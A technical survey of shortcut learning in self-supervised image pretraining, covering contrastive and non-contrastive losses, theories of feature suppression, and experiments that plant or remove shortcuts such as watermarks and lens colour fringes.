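# Shortcut learning in self-supervised pretraining and adversarial reweighting of views

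## Self-supervised pretraining, views and shortcut features

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network learns a *pretext task*, such as predicting a hidden part of a picture, whose answers a program can work out from the data alone. Developers use this task only to train the *encoder*, the part of the network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called the input's *representation*. They then use the encoder for a task where labels are scarce, such as finding lesions in a scan.

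An encoder can solve the pretext task using features that are of little use for later tasks, known as *shortcuts*. A watermark, the colour fringes of a lens or the noise of a particular sensor may be enough to get the answers right, but an encoder that detects only watermarks is little help in radiology. One family of remedies adds an adversary, which is a second network or simply a rule that alters the inputs to make the pretext task harder. Whether this helps depends a good deal on the pretext task.

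### Making a task out of unlabelled data

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two neighbouring patches out of a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight possible positions the second had occupied relative to the first. No one has to label the patches by hand, because the program that cuts them out records their positions. A network that recognises a cat's ear and eye can place one relative to the other, and the researchers hoped that the network would have to learn to recognise such things to do the task well.

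Later methods mostly work with *views*. A view is a version of an input that the encoder receives, such as a crop, a masked or recoloured copy, or a single modality like the soundtrack of a video. In a contrastive task, the network has to match views that come from the same input. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two views of every image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, and trains the network to find each view's partner among all the other views in the batch. SimCLR became a common baseline.

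The loss behind it is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* for predicting the near future of speech and other signals. With a similarity score and a temperature, as in SimCLR, it reads, for one view:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z, z^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(s(z, z^{+})/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(s(z, z^{-}_{k})/\tau)}$$

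Here $z$ is the vector that the network computes for a given view (the anchor), $z^{+}$ is the vector of its partner (the positive), and $z^{-}_{1}, \dots, z^{-}_{M}$ are the vectors of $M$ views of other inputs (the negatives). The function $s$ measures similarity, usually as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The contrastive temperature is $\tau > 0$, and a small $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the positive among the $M+1$ candidates. The loss is $\log(M+1)$ if every candidate gets equal probability, and it approaches zero as the probability of the positive approaches 1. The training loss is the average over all anchors. The vector $z$ is normally the output of a small extra network on top of the encoder, and developers discard this extra network after pretraining.

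Masked prediction does not need a paired view. In a masked autoencoder, an encoder $f$ maps the visible part of an image, $x_{\text{vis}}$, to a representation, and a decoder $g$ predicts the hidden part, $x_{\text{hid}}$, from it. The loss is the average of $\lVert x_{\text{hid}} - g(f(x_{\text{vis}})) \rVert^2$. The target is a set of fixed pixels, whereas in a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) it is a representation that an encoder computes. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) traces this difference through several methods.

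It is also possible to match views with no negatives at all. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, took two distorted crops of an image and trained the network to give both the same vector. On its own this is a hopeless instruction, because a network that outputs the same vector for every image in the world follows it perfectly. So methods of this kind add a second term to rule that out:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{BV}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \lVert z_{n,v} - \bar{z}_{n} \rVert^{2} \;+\; \lambda\, R(Z)$$

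$B$ is the number of inputs in the batch, $V$ the number of views of each, $z_{n,v}$ the vector for view $v$ of input $n$, and $\bar{z}_{n}$ the average of the vectors for input $n$. The first term is the *alignment loss*, which is zero when all views of an input get the same vector. The anti-collapse term $R(Z)$ is computed over the set $Z$ of all vectors in the batch and grows when they are too similar. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. *SEEC* (2026), which trains encoders on images of the external eye, uses this form with $\lambda = 0.05$.

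In VICReg, $R$ has two terms. One penalises any output dimension whose standard deviation over the batch falls below 1, and the other penalises correlation between dimensions. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) instead pushes the vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution. According to *LeVLJEPA* (2026), methods without negatives now dominate pretraining on images alone, so results from SimCLR and related methods are from a slightly earlier period, though InfoNCE remains the standard contrastive loss.

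### Finding out what an encoder has learned

The pretraining loss is a poor guide to how useful an encoder is, so developers usually evaluate the encoder with a *linear probe*. They freeze the encoder, run labelled examples through it, and train only a linear classifier on the representations. If the classifier does well on new examples, the representations contain the information needed to predict the labels, in a form a linear classifier can use.

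Van den Oord and colleagues used such a probe on speech. A linear classifier trained on their representations identified phones (the basic sounds of speech) from 41 possible classes with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 27.6% for an untrained network and 74.6% for a network of the same design trained on the labels. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised its accuracy to 72.5%. The representations therefore contained some information that the linear classifier could not use, so a low probe score is weaker evidence of missing information than it looks.

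Transfer means using the encoder on a later task, often with different data, either through a probe or by *fine-tuning*, which continues training on the new labels and updates the encoder too. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned SimCLR on twelve natural image datasets and matched or beat a strong supervised baseline on ten. Fine-tuning can teach the encoder some of what pretraining missed, so a frozen encoder gives a cleaner test of what pretraining learned.

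### Shortcut and collapse

Doersch and colleagues ran into two different failures in the same project. The first was *representation collapse*, in which the encoder maps all inputs to the same or nearly the same vector, or to vectors that vary along only a few dimensions. Their network's upper layers output zeros for every pair of patches, and it gave all eight positions the same probability. The network was useless, and this was visible in its loss. Batch normalisation, a standard operation that forces activations to vary across examples, fixed the problem.

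The other failure was harder to notice because the network was doing well. Lenses focus different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green channel is slightly shrunk towards the centre of the image. For some photographs, the network had learned to use the resulting colour fringes to work out each patch's position relative to the lens. It could then derive the patches' relative position without recognising any objects. To prevent this, Doersch and colleagues either randomly dropped two of the three colour channels from each patch or projected out green and magenta.

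*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that no definition of "shortcut" satisfies everyone. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) define them by the pretext task alone, as easily learned features that predict the pretext label and let the network stop learning. They chose this definition because developers often do not know the later task in advance, and any feature could be needed for some task, as watermarks are for watermark detection.

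Still, shortcuts are a concern because they can make an encoder less useful, so the definition should refer to the encoder's intended tasks. A *shortcut feature* is one that lowers the pretraining loss but does not support those tasks, or stops supporting them when the data change. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the later task as well as the pretext task. If the network has to predict how far an image has been rotated, one agency's logo on thousands of photographs is enough, because upright lettering shows which way is up. The same logo is nearly useless for InfoNCE, because the negatives carry it too. A contrastive shortcut has to stay the same across the views of one input and differ between inputs.

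Take a photograph of a horse, then, with a random watermark in the corner that no other photograph shares and that both of its views preserve. Suppose that the collection contains ten equally common subjects, that there are 255 negatives and that $\tau = 0.1$. Suppose also that two vectors have similarity 1 if the encoder sees the same thing in both views and 0 otherwise. The losses are then a matter of arithmetic:

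| What the encoder's vector depends on | Alignment loss | InfoNCE | Probe accuracy for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (collapse) | 0 | 5.55 | 10% |
| The watermark only | 0 | 0.01 | 10% |
| The subject only | 0 | 3.26 | 100% |

The first two encoders, the collapsed one and the one that reads watermarks, both score at chance on the probe, but the loss separates them completely. A collapsed encoder fails any objective that contains negatives or an anti-collapse term. Under VICReg's published settings, its penalty would be 49.5, whereas an encoder that spread the watermark's random values evenly over its output dimensions could come close to zero. The shortcut encoder already satisfies its objective. The encoder that recognises horses has a higher InfoNCE loss than the one that reads watermarks, because about 25 of the negatives are also horses and it cannot tell them from the partner.

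Something very similar happens in practice. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a different random patch in the top left corner of each training image, and SimCLR's loss quickly fell to almost zero. The patches also reduced linear probe accuracy to chance, from about 70% to 10.00% on STL-10 (ten classes) and from about 15% to 0.10% on ImageNet (a thousand classes).

A collapsed encoder would also score exactly at chance, but Wang and colleagues ruled this out by reconstructing images from the representations. SimCLR's representations yielded the watermark and no meaningful trace of the rest of the picture. A collapsed encoder gives every image the same vector, so it could not have produced a different watermark each time. The encoders were small and the planted cue was about as easy to exploit as a cue can be, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary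 photographs. The watermark hardly affected a masked autoencoder, whose accuracy on STL-10 rose slightly to 56.14%, plausibly because the patch covered only a ninth of the image and the model still had to reconstruct the rest. However, the masked autoencoder also had a different architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pixel loss.

The two failures are less distinct in real encoders than in the table. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that its 128-dimensional output vectors spanned fewer than 128 dimensions. Negatives had prevented complete collapse, in which every input gets the same vector, but not this *dimensional* collapse. An anti-collapse term also doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps every valuable feature. *Predictive Closure* (2026)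 notes that an encoder with a limited output size must leave some features out whenever the input has more than fit.

*JECT* (2026) describes an in-between case in chest CT scans, where the model's representation of lesions weakens but does not collapse in the ordinary sense. A JEPA computes its own targets, so it can lower its error at a hidden lesion by representing lesions less, which a model with fixed pixel targets cannot do. When the developers kept the JEPA objective and added a second target drawn from the radiologist's report, the encoder's score for detecting the main lesions rose from 0.886 to 0.967, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

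### What an adversary can do to the views

An adversary can alter, select or weight the views. To alter them, Minderer and colleagues placed a small image-to-image network, which they called a lens, in front of the encoder and trained it to raise the pretext loss. They penalized the distance between the original and altered images to keep the lens from blanking everything out. An adversary that selects views gives the encoder the crops or masks that are currently hard for it, without changing their content. An adversary that weights views keeps all of them but multiplies each view's loss by a non-negative weight. The weights sum to one and are larger where the encoder does badly. A lens can paint over a watermark that appears in every view of a horse photo, but selection and weighting can help only if some of the available views lack the watermark.

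The gradient of InfoNCE partly explains why a harder task should produce better features. The pull of an anchor towards its partner is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network already gives to the right candidate. For the watermark encoder in the table, $1 - p$ is about 0.01, so the training signal for learning about horses is roughly a hundredth of its initial strength. Covering the watermark raises the loss back to 5.55. Recognising the subject would then lower it to 3.26, so training pushes the encoder to learn to do so.

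Evidence for this comes from tasks that researchers made harder by hand. With cropping or any other single transformation, SimCLR could match the two views of an image almost perfectly but still learned poor features. Chen and colleagues suspected that it was relying on colour, since two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colour histograms. When they raised the strength of the colour distortion from an eighth to full, probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a supervised network fell from 77.0% to 75.7% under the same change. Stronger distortion therefore helped only the network whose pretext task could be solved with a shortcut.

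The speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues include a similar comparison, made by varying the negatives. The probe for phones reached 57.3% accuracy when the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because the model can use the voice to identify the positive when the speakers differ, but not when every candidate has the same voice.

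But a harder task does not always lead the encoder to learn more useful features. Jing and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, the network's weights for a direction shrink away if the views vary more along it than the data do. Distortion removes shortcuts this way, and it would remove useful features in the same way. The encoder may also switch to another shortcut. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tried training the blocks of a language model with InfoNCE by having each block pick out its own future states. The blocks solved the task by encoding only a word's position in the text, not its content. Using negatives from the same position in other texts prevented this, but the blocks then identified the document instead, still without predicting anything about what came next.

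## Theory: why the objective can be solved by a shortcut

The language-model blocks that switched from word position to document identity did their pretext task well with either feature. The InfoNCE loss falls whenever an encoder finds the matching candidate, whatever feature it uses. Four theories of why an encoder settles on a shortcut trace the problem to the loss, the training algorithm, the augmentation and the information that the views share. Each theory relies on a model far simpler than a real network.

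### More than one encoder reaches the minimum

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun et al., 2021) studies *feature suppression*, in which an encoder learns some of the features that would solve the task and leaves out others that are equally valid. In the paper's model, every input has several independent hidden features, such as a subject, a background and a watermark, each uniformly distributed over a sphere. A fixed function turns these features into an image without losing any information, and the encoder maps the image to a point on a sphere of the same dimension.

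An encoder *suppresses* a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, so no probe can recover the value from them. It *distinguishes* the feature if different values always give outputs in separate regions.

As the number of negatives grows, InfoNCE approaches the following loss, up to terms that do not depend on the encoder $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^{+})\rVert^{2} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x^{+}} \log \mathbb{E}_{x^{-}}\, e^{f(x^{+})^{\top} f(x^{-})/\tau}$$

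Here $x$ and $x^{+}$ are two views of one input, and $x^{-}$ is a view of a different input. The first term is zero if both views always get the same vector. Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proved in 2020 that the second term is smallest when the outputs cover the sphere evenly.

An encoder that outputs only the value of the watermark minimises both terms of the loss. The first term is zero because both views carry the same watermark, and the second is at its minimum because watermarks are spread evenly over the sphere. The same argument works for an encoder that outputs only the subject. Both encoders therefore reach the lowest possible loss, and because the features are independent, each one suppresses the feature that the other distinguishes. This is essentially the whole proof of Proposition 1, and it means that a developer cannot rule out suppression by minimising the loss more thoroughly.

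This result is consistent with the horse photograph, where the watermark encoder had a much lower loss than the subject encoder because some of the negatives were also horses. In the model of Robinson and colleagues, no two images agree on any feature, so the proposition covers the case most favorable to the useful feature. Even if the subject identified every image as precisely as the watermark does, the loss would not favor learning it. Real subjects are coarser than that, which makes the loss lower for the watermark.

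Robinson and colleagues also looked for suppression in 33 SimCLR encoders, which they trained with different settings on images whose shape, colour and texture each took ten values. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss had a lower probe error for colour but a higher one for shape and texture. Seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with copies of a digit followed the same pattern, with the digit in place of colour. The encoder with the lowest loss can therefore be a poor choice. However, these correlations do not show that minimising the loss caused the higher errors, because a setting such as the temperature can change both the loss and the features.

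In this model, the inputs that the encoder has to tell apart determine whether it suppresses a feature. Proposition 2 states that if the positive and all the negatives have the same background as the anchor, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses the background. Such an encoder must spread its outputs evenly over the whole sphere for each background separately, so the outputs carry no information about the background.

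This fits the effect of same-speaker negatives in the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, and of same-position negatives on the language-model blocks. The proposition identifies which features an encoder must drop but not which of the remaining features it will learn, so the blocks could switch to another shortcut.

A negative is hard if it resembles the anchor in the features that the encoder currently uses, so training on hard negatives pushes the encoder towards other features and away from the ones it had. Robinson and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied the contrastive temperature and, separately, how strongly they favoured hard negatives. With an easy task, their encoders represented colour well and shape and texture badly, and with a hard task it was the other way round. To avoid this trade-off, they designed implicit feature modification, which adversarially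 perturbs the encoder's output vectors.

### Training favours the simpler solution

If several encoders reach the minimum, something other than the loss must determine which one training produces. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is the training algorithm. Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, tends to find simple solutions. The paper models this tendency by studying the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights, among all those that minimise the loss. On this account, training can fully minimise the loss and still leave out the useful feature, whereas earlier work had attributed feature suppression to training getting stuck at a poor local minimum.

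Their inputs are sums of perpendicular features plus noise. One feature gives the class, say cat or dog, and another gives the subclass, fluffy or not. Each picture also has one of $K-2$ irrelevant features, such as a background that may be grass or forest. Feature $k$ has a strength $\phi_k$ and enters the picture with a plus or a minus sign. The augmentation keeps all the features and redraws only the noise. The encoder is linear with $p$ outputs, and in place of InfoNCE Xue and colleagues use the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyse:

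$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top} f(x^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^{\top} f(x^{-}))^{2}\big]$$

The first term falls as the vectors for two views of the same input become more similar. The second term grows when vectors for different inputs point in similar or opposite directions.

Theorem 5.1 concerns encoders with no more outputs than there are features ($p \le K$). It compares the entries of this list:

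$$1,\quad \phi_1^2,\quad \phi_2^2,\quad \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\quad \dots,\quad \frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}$$

The leading 1 comes from the encoder's constant term, and the other entries are the variances of the features. The entries for irrelevant features have a divisor because each of these features appears in only one of every $K-2$ pictures. If the class variance $\phi_1^2$ is not among the $p$ largest entries, then with high probability the minimum-norm solution has no component along the class feature. Other weights with the same loss do have a component along it. They exist because the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training views, so many weights give the same vectors on the training data.

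The cut-off is sharp. Suppose $K = 4$, the encoder has three outputs, and the strengths are 0.8 for the class, 1 for the subclass and 0.5 for the second background feature. If the first background feature has strength 1.1, its variance in the list is 0.605, and the class, at 0.64, is among the top three, so the encoder learns it. If the strength of that background feature rises to 1.2, its variance is 0.72 and it displaces the class. A probe would then tell cats from dogs no better than chance. With a fourth output, the encoder would learn the class again.

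Xue and colleagues trained a linear encoder of this kind by gradient descent, and its weight on the class feature dropped once the competing feature had the larger variance. Training therefore seems to find the minimum-norm solution, at least in this simple model. The theorem also suggests that giving the encoder more outputs could help, and wider deep networks retained more class information when random bits competed with the picture.

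However, more outputs do not always help. Theorem 5.4 assumes that nearly every picture has its own irrelevant feature, and that the augmentation slightly perturbs the class and subclass features but leaves the irrelevant one unchanged. The minimum-norm solution then ignores the class feature, however many outputs the encoder has. The random watermark is an example. It is identical in both views, while the class feature differs slightly between them, so putting any weight on the class feature makes the match worse. The remedy is an augmentation that disturbs the irrelevant feature.

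Theorem 5.4 holds for any non-zero perturbation of the class feature, however small. This is a reason to be wary of applying it directly, because a tiny perturbation barely changes the loss, and only an encoder trained to the exact minimum would have to respond to it.

Xue and colleagues acknowledge a more basic gap: their theorems concern the minimum-norm solution, which training may not reach. They can rewrite contrastive losses of this type as matrix factorisation problems, but in 2023 researchers still disagreed about whether gradient descent on such problems favours a small norm, a low rank or something else. It is therefore a conjecture, backed by simulations, that the theorems describe what training produces.

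An encoder can learn features during training and later lose them. Xue and colleagues trained a deep network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 20 broad labels and 100 finer ones, using a supervised contrastive loss that treats all images with the same broad label as positives. Probe accuracy on the finer labels rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then fell. An analysis of the loss's minimum alone would have missed the period when the network represented the finer distinctions, and stopping training early would have produced a different encoder.

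### Noise that both views inherit

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out how much an augmentation must disturb an irrelevant feature before the encoder drops it, for the case where that feature is noise in the original data. Such noise can serve as a shortcut because both views come from the same noisy image and share its noise, which identifies the image rather well. This shortcut is easy to overlook because people think of noise as random.

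In the model, the data have $k$ useful directions and some pure noise directions. Useful direction $i$ has variance $s_i$ and noise direction $j$ has variance $\lambda_j$. Ordinary augmentation adds variance $\theta$ to each direction, plus fresh noise distributed like the noise in the data but with $\alpha^2$ times the variance. Van Assel and colleagues call $\alpha$ the alignment between augmentation and noise. The encoder is linear and has $k$ outputs.

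They solved this problem exactly for *joint embedding*, which means matching the vectors of two views under a constraint that prevents collapse. The encoder keeps the $k$ directions in which two views of an input share the largest fraction of their variance. For the useful and the noise directions these fractions are

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i + \theta_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \theta_j + \alpha^2 \lambda_j}.$$

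Given unlimited data, the encoder trained on noisy pictures matches the one trained on clean pictures if and only if every useful direction has a higher fraction than every noise direction. Rearranging this condition gives the noise-alignment threshold:

$$\alpha^2 \;>\; \max_j \left( \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} - \frac{\theta_j}{\lambda_j} \right), \qquad \delta = \min_i \frac{s_i}{s_i + \theta_i}$$

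Adding more pictures does not help meet this condition. A larger dataset gives more accurate estimates of the variances but does not change the fractions, so an encoder that selects a noise direction still selects it. More data does help in supervised learning. Two photographs of cats have the same label but different noise, so a classifier with enough examples learns that the noise does not predict the label. Van Assel and colleagues prove that, in their model, enough labelled data removes the noise under any alignment. In joint embedding, each positive pair comes from a single picture, so only the augmentation can make the noise differ within the pair.

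Reconstruction, in which a decoder must restore the original picture from an augmented one, has its own threshold. A linear reconstruction model ranks a useful direction by $s_i/\sqrt{s_i+\theta_i}$ and a noise direction by the corresponding expression. This measure grows with the size of a feature, whereas the fraction used in joint embedding does not. The next table gives both thresholds for the case where useful directions have variance 1 and ordinary augmentation adds 0.25 to that variance but nothing to the noise directions.

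| Variance of the noise | $\alpha^2$ needed for joint embedding | $\alpha^2$ needed for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.25 | none |
| 1 | above 0.25 | above 0.25 |
| 10 | above 0.25 | above 11.5 |

Reconstruction ignores weak noise without help, but strong noise makes up much of the picture the decoder must restore, so the encoder keeps it. Joint embedding needs the same modest amount of fresh noise in every row. Van Assel and colleagues conclude that reconstruction suits data with weak irrelevant features and joint embedding suits data with strong ones.

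This helps to explain why Wang and colleagues' watermark ruined SimCLR but not a masked autoencoder. In the linear model, a small patch that the augmentation never randomizes is weak noise with $\alpha = 0$, which makes joint embedding fail but not reconstruction. Strong noise hurt reconstruction more when Van Assel and colleagues corrupted ImageNet images. Between the mildest and severest corruption, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its probe accuracy on average, compared with 10.5% for the joint-embedding method DINO.

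The threshold also depends on how much variance the augmentation adds to the useful features. If it adds 1 instead of 0.25, $\delta$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and joint embedding needs an $\alpha^2$ above 1, four times as much as before. An adversary that mainly changes useful features would therefore make the encoder more likely to learn the noise instead.

Meeting the threshold requires a way to produce more of the same noise. Patil and Wang (2026), in *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation*, point out that developers often lack the necessary noise model, and that noise in microscopy usually depends on pixel brightness, which the additive model leaves out. They learn a transformation of pixel values that makes the noise roughly uniform, estimate the clean picture in the transformed values, add fresh noise for each view and transform back. This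 extends the idea beyond the theorem's assumptions, but still treats noise as independent between pixels.

### What the views ought to share

Sensor noise is a relatively easy case because everyone agrees that it is useless. For most features, nobody can be sure of that before choosing a later task, so methods that match views have to assume that each view alone contains enough information for the later tasks. Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, call this the *multi-view assumption* and credit it to Sridharan and Kakade (2008). If it is true, the views share everything those tasks need, and the encoder can discard the rest without loss.

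Cases where the assumption fails are easy to find. If only one of two crops of a street scene contains a distant road sign, an encoder that keeps only shared information will discard the sign, even if the task is to read it. Colour distortion likewise leads the encoder to discard colour, which some tasks need. Seitzer and colleagues treat the assumption as an idealisation whose accuracy depends on the views and the task. It was still useful to them, since they derived a training objective from it and trained encoders with up to 7 billion parameters. The largest beat the leading encoder DINOv3 at panoptic segmentation (assigning every pixel to an object or a background region) after training on a twelfth as much data.

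But the assumption only justifies discarding information that the views do not share, not a watermark they have in common.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, dealt with the other half. They used mutual information, written $I(a; b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. Their *InfoMin principle* holds that the best views of an input $x$ for a task with label $y$ solve

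$$\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y).$$

Each view should contain everything about the label that the input contains, and the two views should otherwise share as little as possible. If they share too much, the representation carries irrelevant features that can hurt accuracy on new data, but if they share too little, the encoder misses information that the task needs. Accuracy should therefore rise and then fall as the views share less.

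Tian and colleagues observed this when they used pairs of 64-pixel patches from the same photograph as views and moved the patches apart. Probe accuracy was highest at an offset of 128 pixels and fell at larger offsets. They found similar peaks when they varied the strength of cropping and of colour distortion.

A more informative experiment used videos of a digit moving over a fixed photograph. The first view was a series of frames, and the second was an image built to share only chosen factors with a later frame. When the views shared only the digit and its position, a probe misclassified 14.5% of digits. When they also shared the background photograph, the error rose to 88.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. Adding shared information had left the encoder almost unable to recognise digits. But which pair of views is better depends on the task. When the task was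 to classify the backgrounds, the first pair gave an error of 88.9% and the second 56.3%.

The same experiment shows that the proof behind the principle does not cover the encoders that training produces. Tian and colleagues prove that the InfoMin views lead to the best representation if the encoders are *minimal sufficient*, meaning that they keep all the information the views share and nothing else. When the views shared the digit and the background, a minimal sufficient encoder would have kept the digit, but the trained encoder did not. Robinson and colleagues also show that, in their model, an encoder can reach the minimum of InfoNCE while discarding features that both views contain. The advice to make views share little beyond what the task needs may still be good, and perhaps even better because encoders do not keep everything.

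The constraint is hard to enforce in practice because a developer without labels can try to reduce the information that the views share, but cannot check whether they still share the information the task needs. When Tian and colleagues trained a view generator adversarially without labels, it usually reduced the shared information too far.

### How much a short code leaves to be learned

A small calculation shows how few bits a shortcut needs to make the loss small. Suppose every image carries a random code of $k$ bits, both views preserve the code, and the encoder represents only the code. There are $N$ candidates, one positive and $N-1$ negatives.

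The encoder gives a very high similarity to every candidate with the anchor's code and a very low one to the rest. The positive always has the right code. If $C$ of the negatives happen to have it too, the network can do no better than divide the probability equally among $C+1$ candidates, and the loss is $\ln(1+C)$. Each negative has the anchor's code with probability $2^{-k}$, so $C$ is $(N-1)/2^k$ on average. The logarithm is concave, so the average of $\ln(1+C)$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $1+C$ (Jensen's inequality):

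$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}] \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N-1}{2^{k}}\right)$$

With $N = 512$, an encoder that guesses at random has a loss of $\ln 512$, or 6.24 nats. The table gives the bound for three code lengths. Its last column gives the bound for an encoder that also recognises the photograph's subject, assuming ten equally common subjects.

| Bits in the code | Loss with the code alone, at most | Anchors with at least one negative that has the same code | Loss with the code and the subject, at most |
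|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.49 | nearly 100% | 1.43 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 86% | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 12% | 0.01 |

The InfoNCE loss cannot go below zero, so the second column is also an upper bound on how much all the other features together could still reduce it. With a 4-bit code, learning the subject would lower the loss by about 2 nats. With a 12-bit code, learning everything else about the photograph, including its subject, would lower it by at most 0.12 nats.

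Training strongly pushes the encoder to learn the code, even if it has already learned the subject. An encoder that learned the subject first would have a loss of about 3.95, and adding the 12-bit code would lower it by another 3.9. The pressure to learn the subject is strong only while the encoder does not know the code.

The third column shows that with 12 bits, 88% of anchors have no negative with the same code. The network already gives the positive a probability close to 1 for these anchors, so they contribute almost no gradient. The useful training signal comes from the other 12%, where a negative matches the anchor's code by chance and the encoder needs another feature to separate them. These chance matches are the hard negatives of Proposition 2.

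Adding negatives helps very slowly. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) planted codes like these in real images and noted that the batch size has to grow exponentially as the number of bits grows linearly. By the formula, a 12-bit code would need about 131,000 candidates to leave the 3.49 nats that a 4-bit code leaves with 512. A 20-bit code would need over 33 million, many times the number of images in ImageNet.

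Changing the candidates or the views is far more effective. If the developer could choose all 511 negatives to have the anchor's code, the code would not help identify the positive, and the loss from using the code alone would return to 6.24. Drawing a new code for each view would have the same effect. Even hiding 8 of the 12 bits in one view would raise the bound from 0.12 to 3.49, and learning the subject would again lower the loss substantially. This is the best theoretical argument for an adversary that alters views, though it assumes that the adversary finds the code and leaves the subject intact.

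The figures assume that similarities can be arbitrarily extreme and that the encoder can easily learn the code. With cosine similarities of 1 for a matching code and 0 otherwise, and a temperature of 0.1, the bound would rise by at most about 0.02 nats. A 12-bit code hidden in an encrypted pattern would lower the calculated loss as much as an easily learned one, but no encoder would find it.

### Where the accounts agree, and how far they reach

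In all these models, training favours features that stay the same across views of an input and differ between inputs, whether or not the later task needs them. A lower loss or a larger dataset therefore does not guarantee that the representation contains the useful features. Researchers can use what they know about the later task to choose views and negatives, and this choice can change the outcome in every model. They can also use labels: Xue and colleagues prove that adding a supervised contrastive term to the self-supervised loss can make the minimum-norm solution keep both class and subclass features, even where each loss alone would lose one of them.

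An adversary that raises the pretraining loss tends to remove whatever feature the encoder is currently using. This can help if the feature is a shortcut and do harm if it is the subject of the photograph, but an adversary with access only to the pretraining loss cannot distinguish the two cases.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to large networks. Both linear models rank fixed directions in the data, by variance or by the fraction of variance that views share. A deep network builds its own features, and some are much easier to build than others. Robinson and colleagues found that a probe could predict colour well from an encoder with random weights, which gives colour an advantage over shape that is unrelated to its variance. Their theory does not account for this advantage, because it allows the encoder to be any function and treats every feature as equally easy to build.

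Taking the number of negatives to infinity also removes the upper bound on how much shared information InfoNCE can measure. With $N$ candidates, that bound is $\ln N$ nats, which is 9 bits for 512 candidates. Much of the pressure towards shortcuts in the code example comes from this bound.

The models also assume that features are independent, or nearly so. In photographs, cows tend to stand on grass, so an encoder that represented only the background would still give a probe some information about the animal. Complete suppression of the kind the theorems describe should therefore be rarer in natural images than in images with planted features. But a probe may then appear to show that the encoder represents cows when it represents only grass, and this error will be visible only in images of cows against other backgrounds, such as a beach.

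The theorems concern the vector that enters the loss, which usually comes from a small extra network that developers discard after pretraining. Chen, Luo and Li note that the layer before this network, which developers keep, gives a much better representation. That layer can retain a feature that is absent from the loss vector, so a proof that the loss vector suppresses a feature does not show that the kept layer lacks it.

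## Experiments that plant or remove a shortcut

The theorems show that an encoder can lose a useful feature, but not how often a deep network does so or how much accuracy drops as a result. Researchers test this by adding a shortcut to the data or removing one, keeping the rest of the training the same, and comparing what a probe can recover from the resulting encoders.

### Colour fringes and jigsaw puzzles

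The first shortcuts that researchers removed occurred naturally. Doersch and colleagues expected that in their patch task, lines crossing the border between touching patches would show how the patches fit together. They therefore left a gap of 48 pixels, about half the width of a patch, and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction. They did not expect the colour fringes, which revealed each patch's position relative to the lens.

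In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) trained a network to identify how nine tiles from one photograph had been shuffled. This task had three shortcuts. Neighbouring tiles have similar brightness and contrast, so they normalised each tile separately. Edges continue from one tile into the next, so they cut each 64-pixel tile from a random place in an 85-pixel cell, leaving an average gap of 21 pixels between tiles. The third shortcut was the colour fringes again. To weaken it, they used only the central square of each photograph, where the fringes are smallest, mixed greyscale images into the training data and shifted the colour channels relative to one another.

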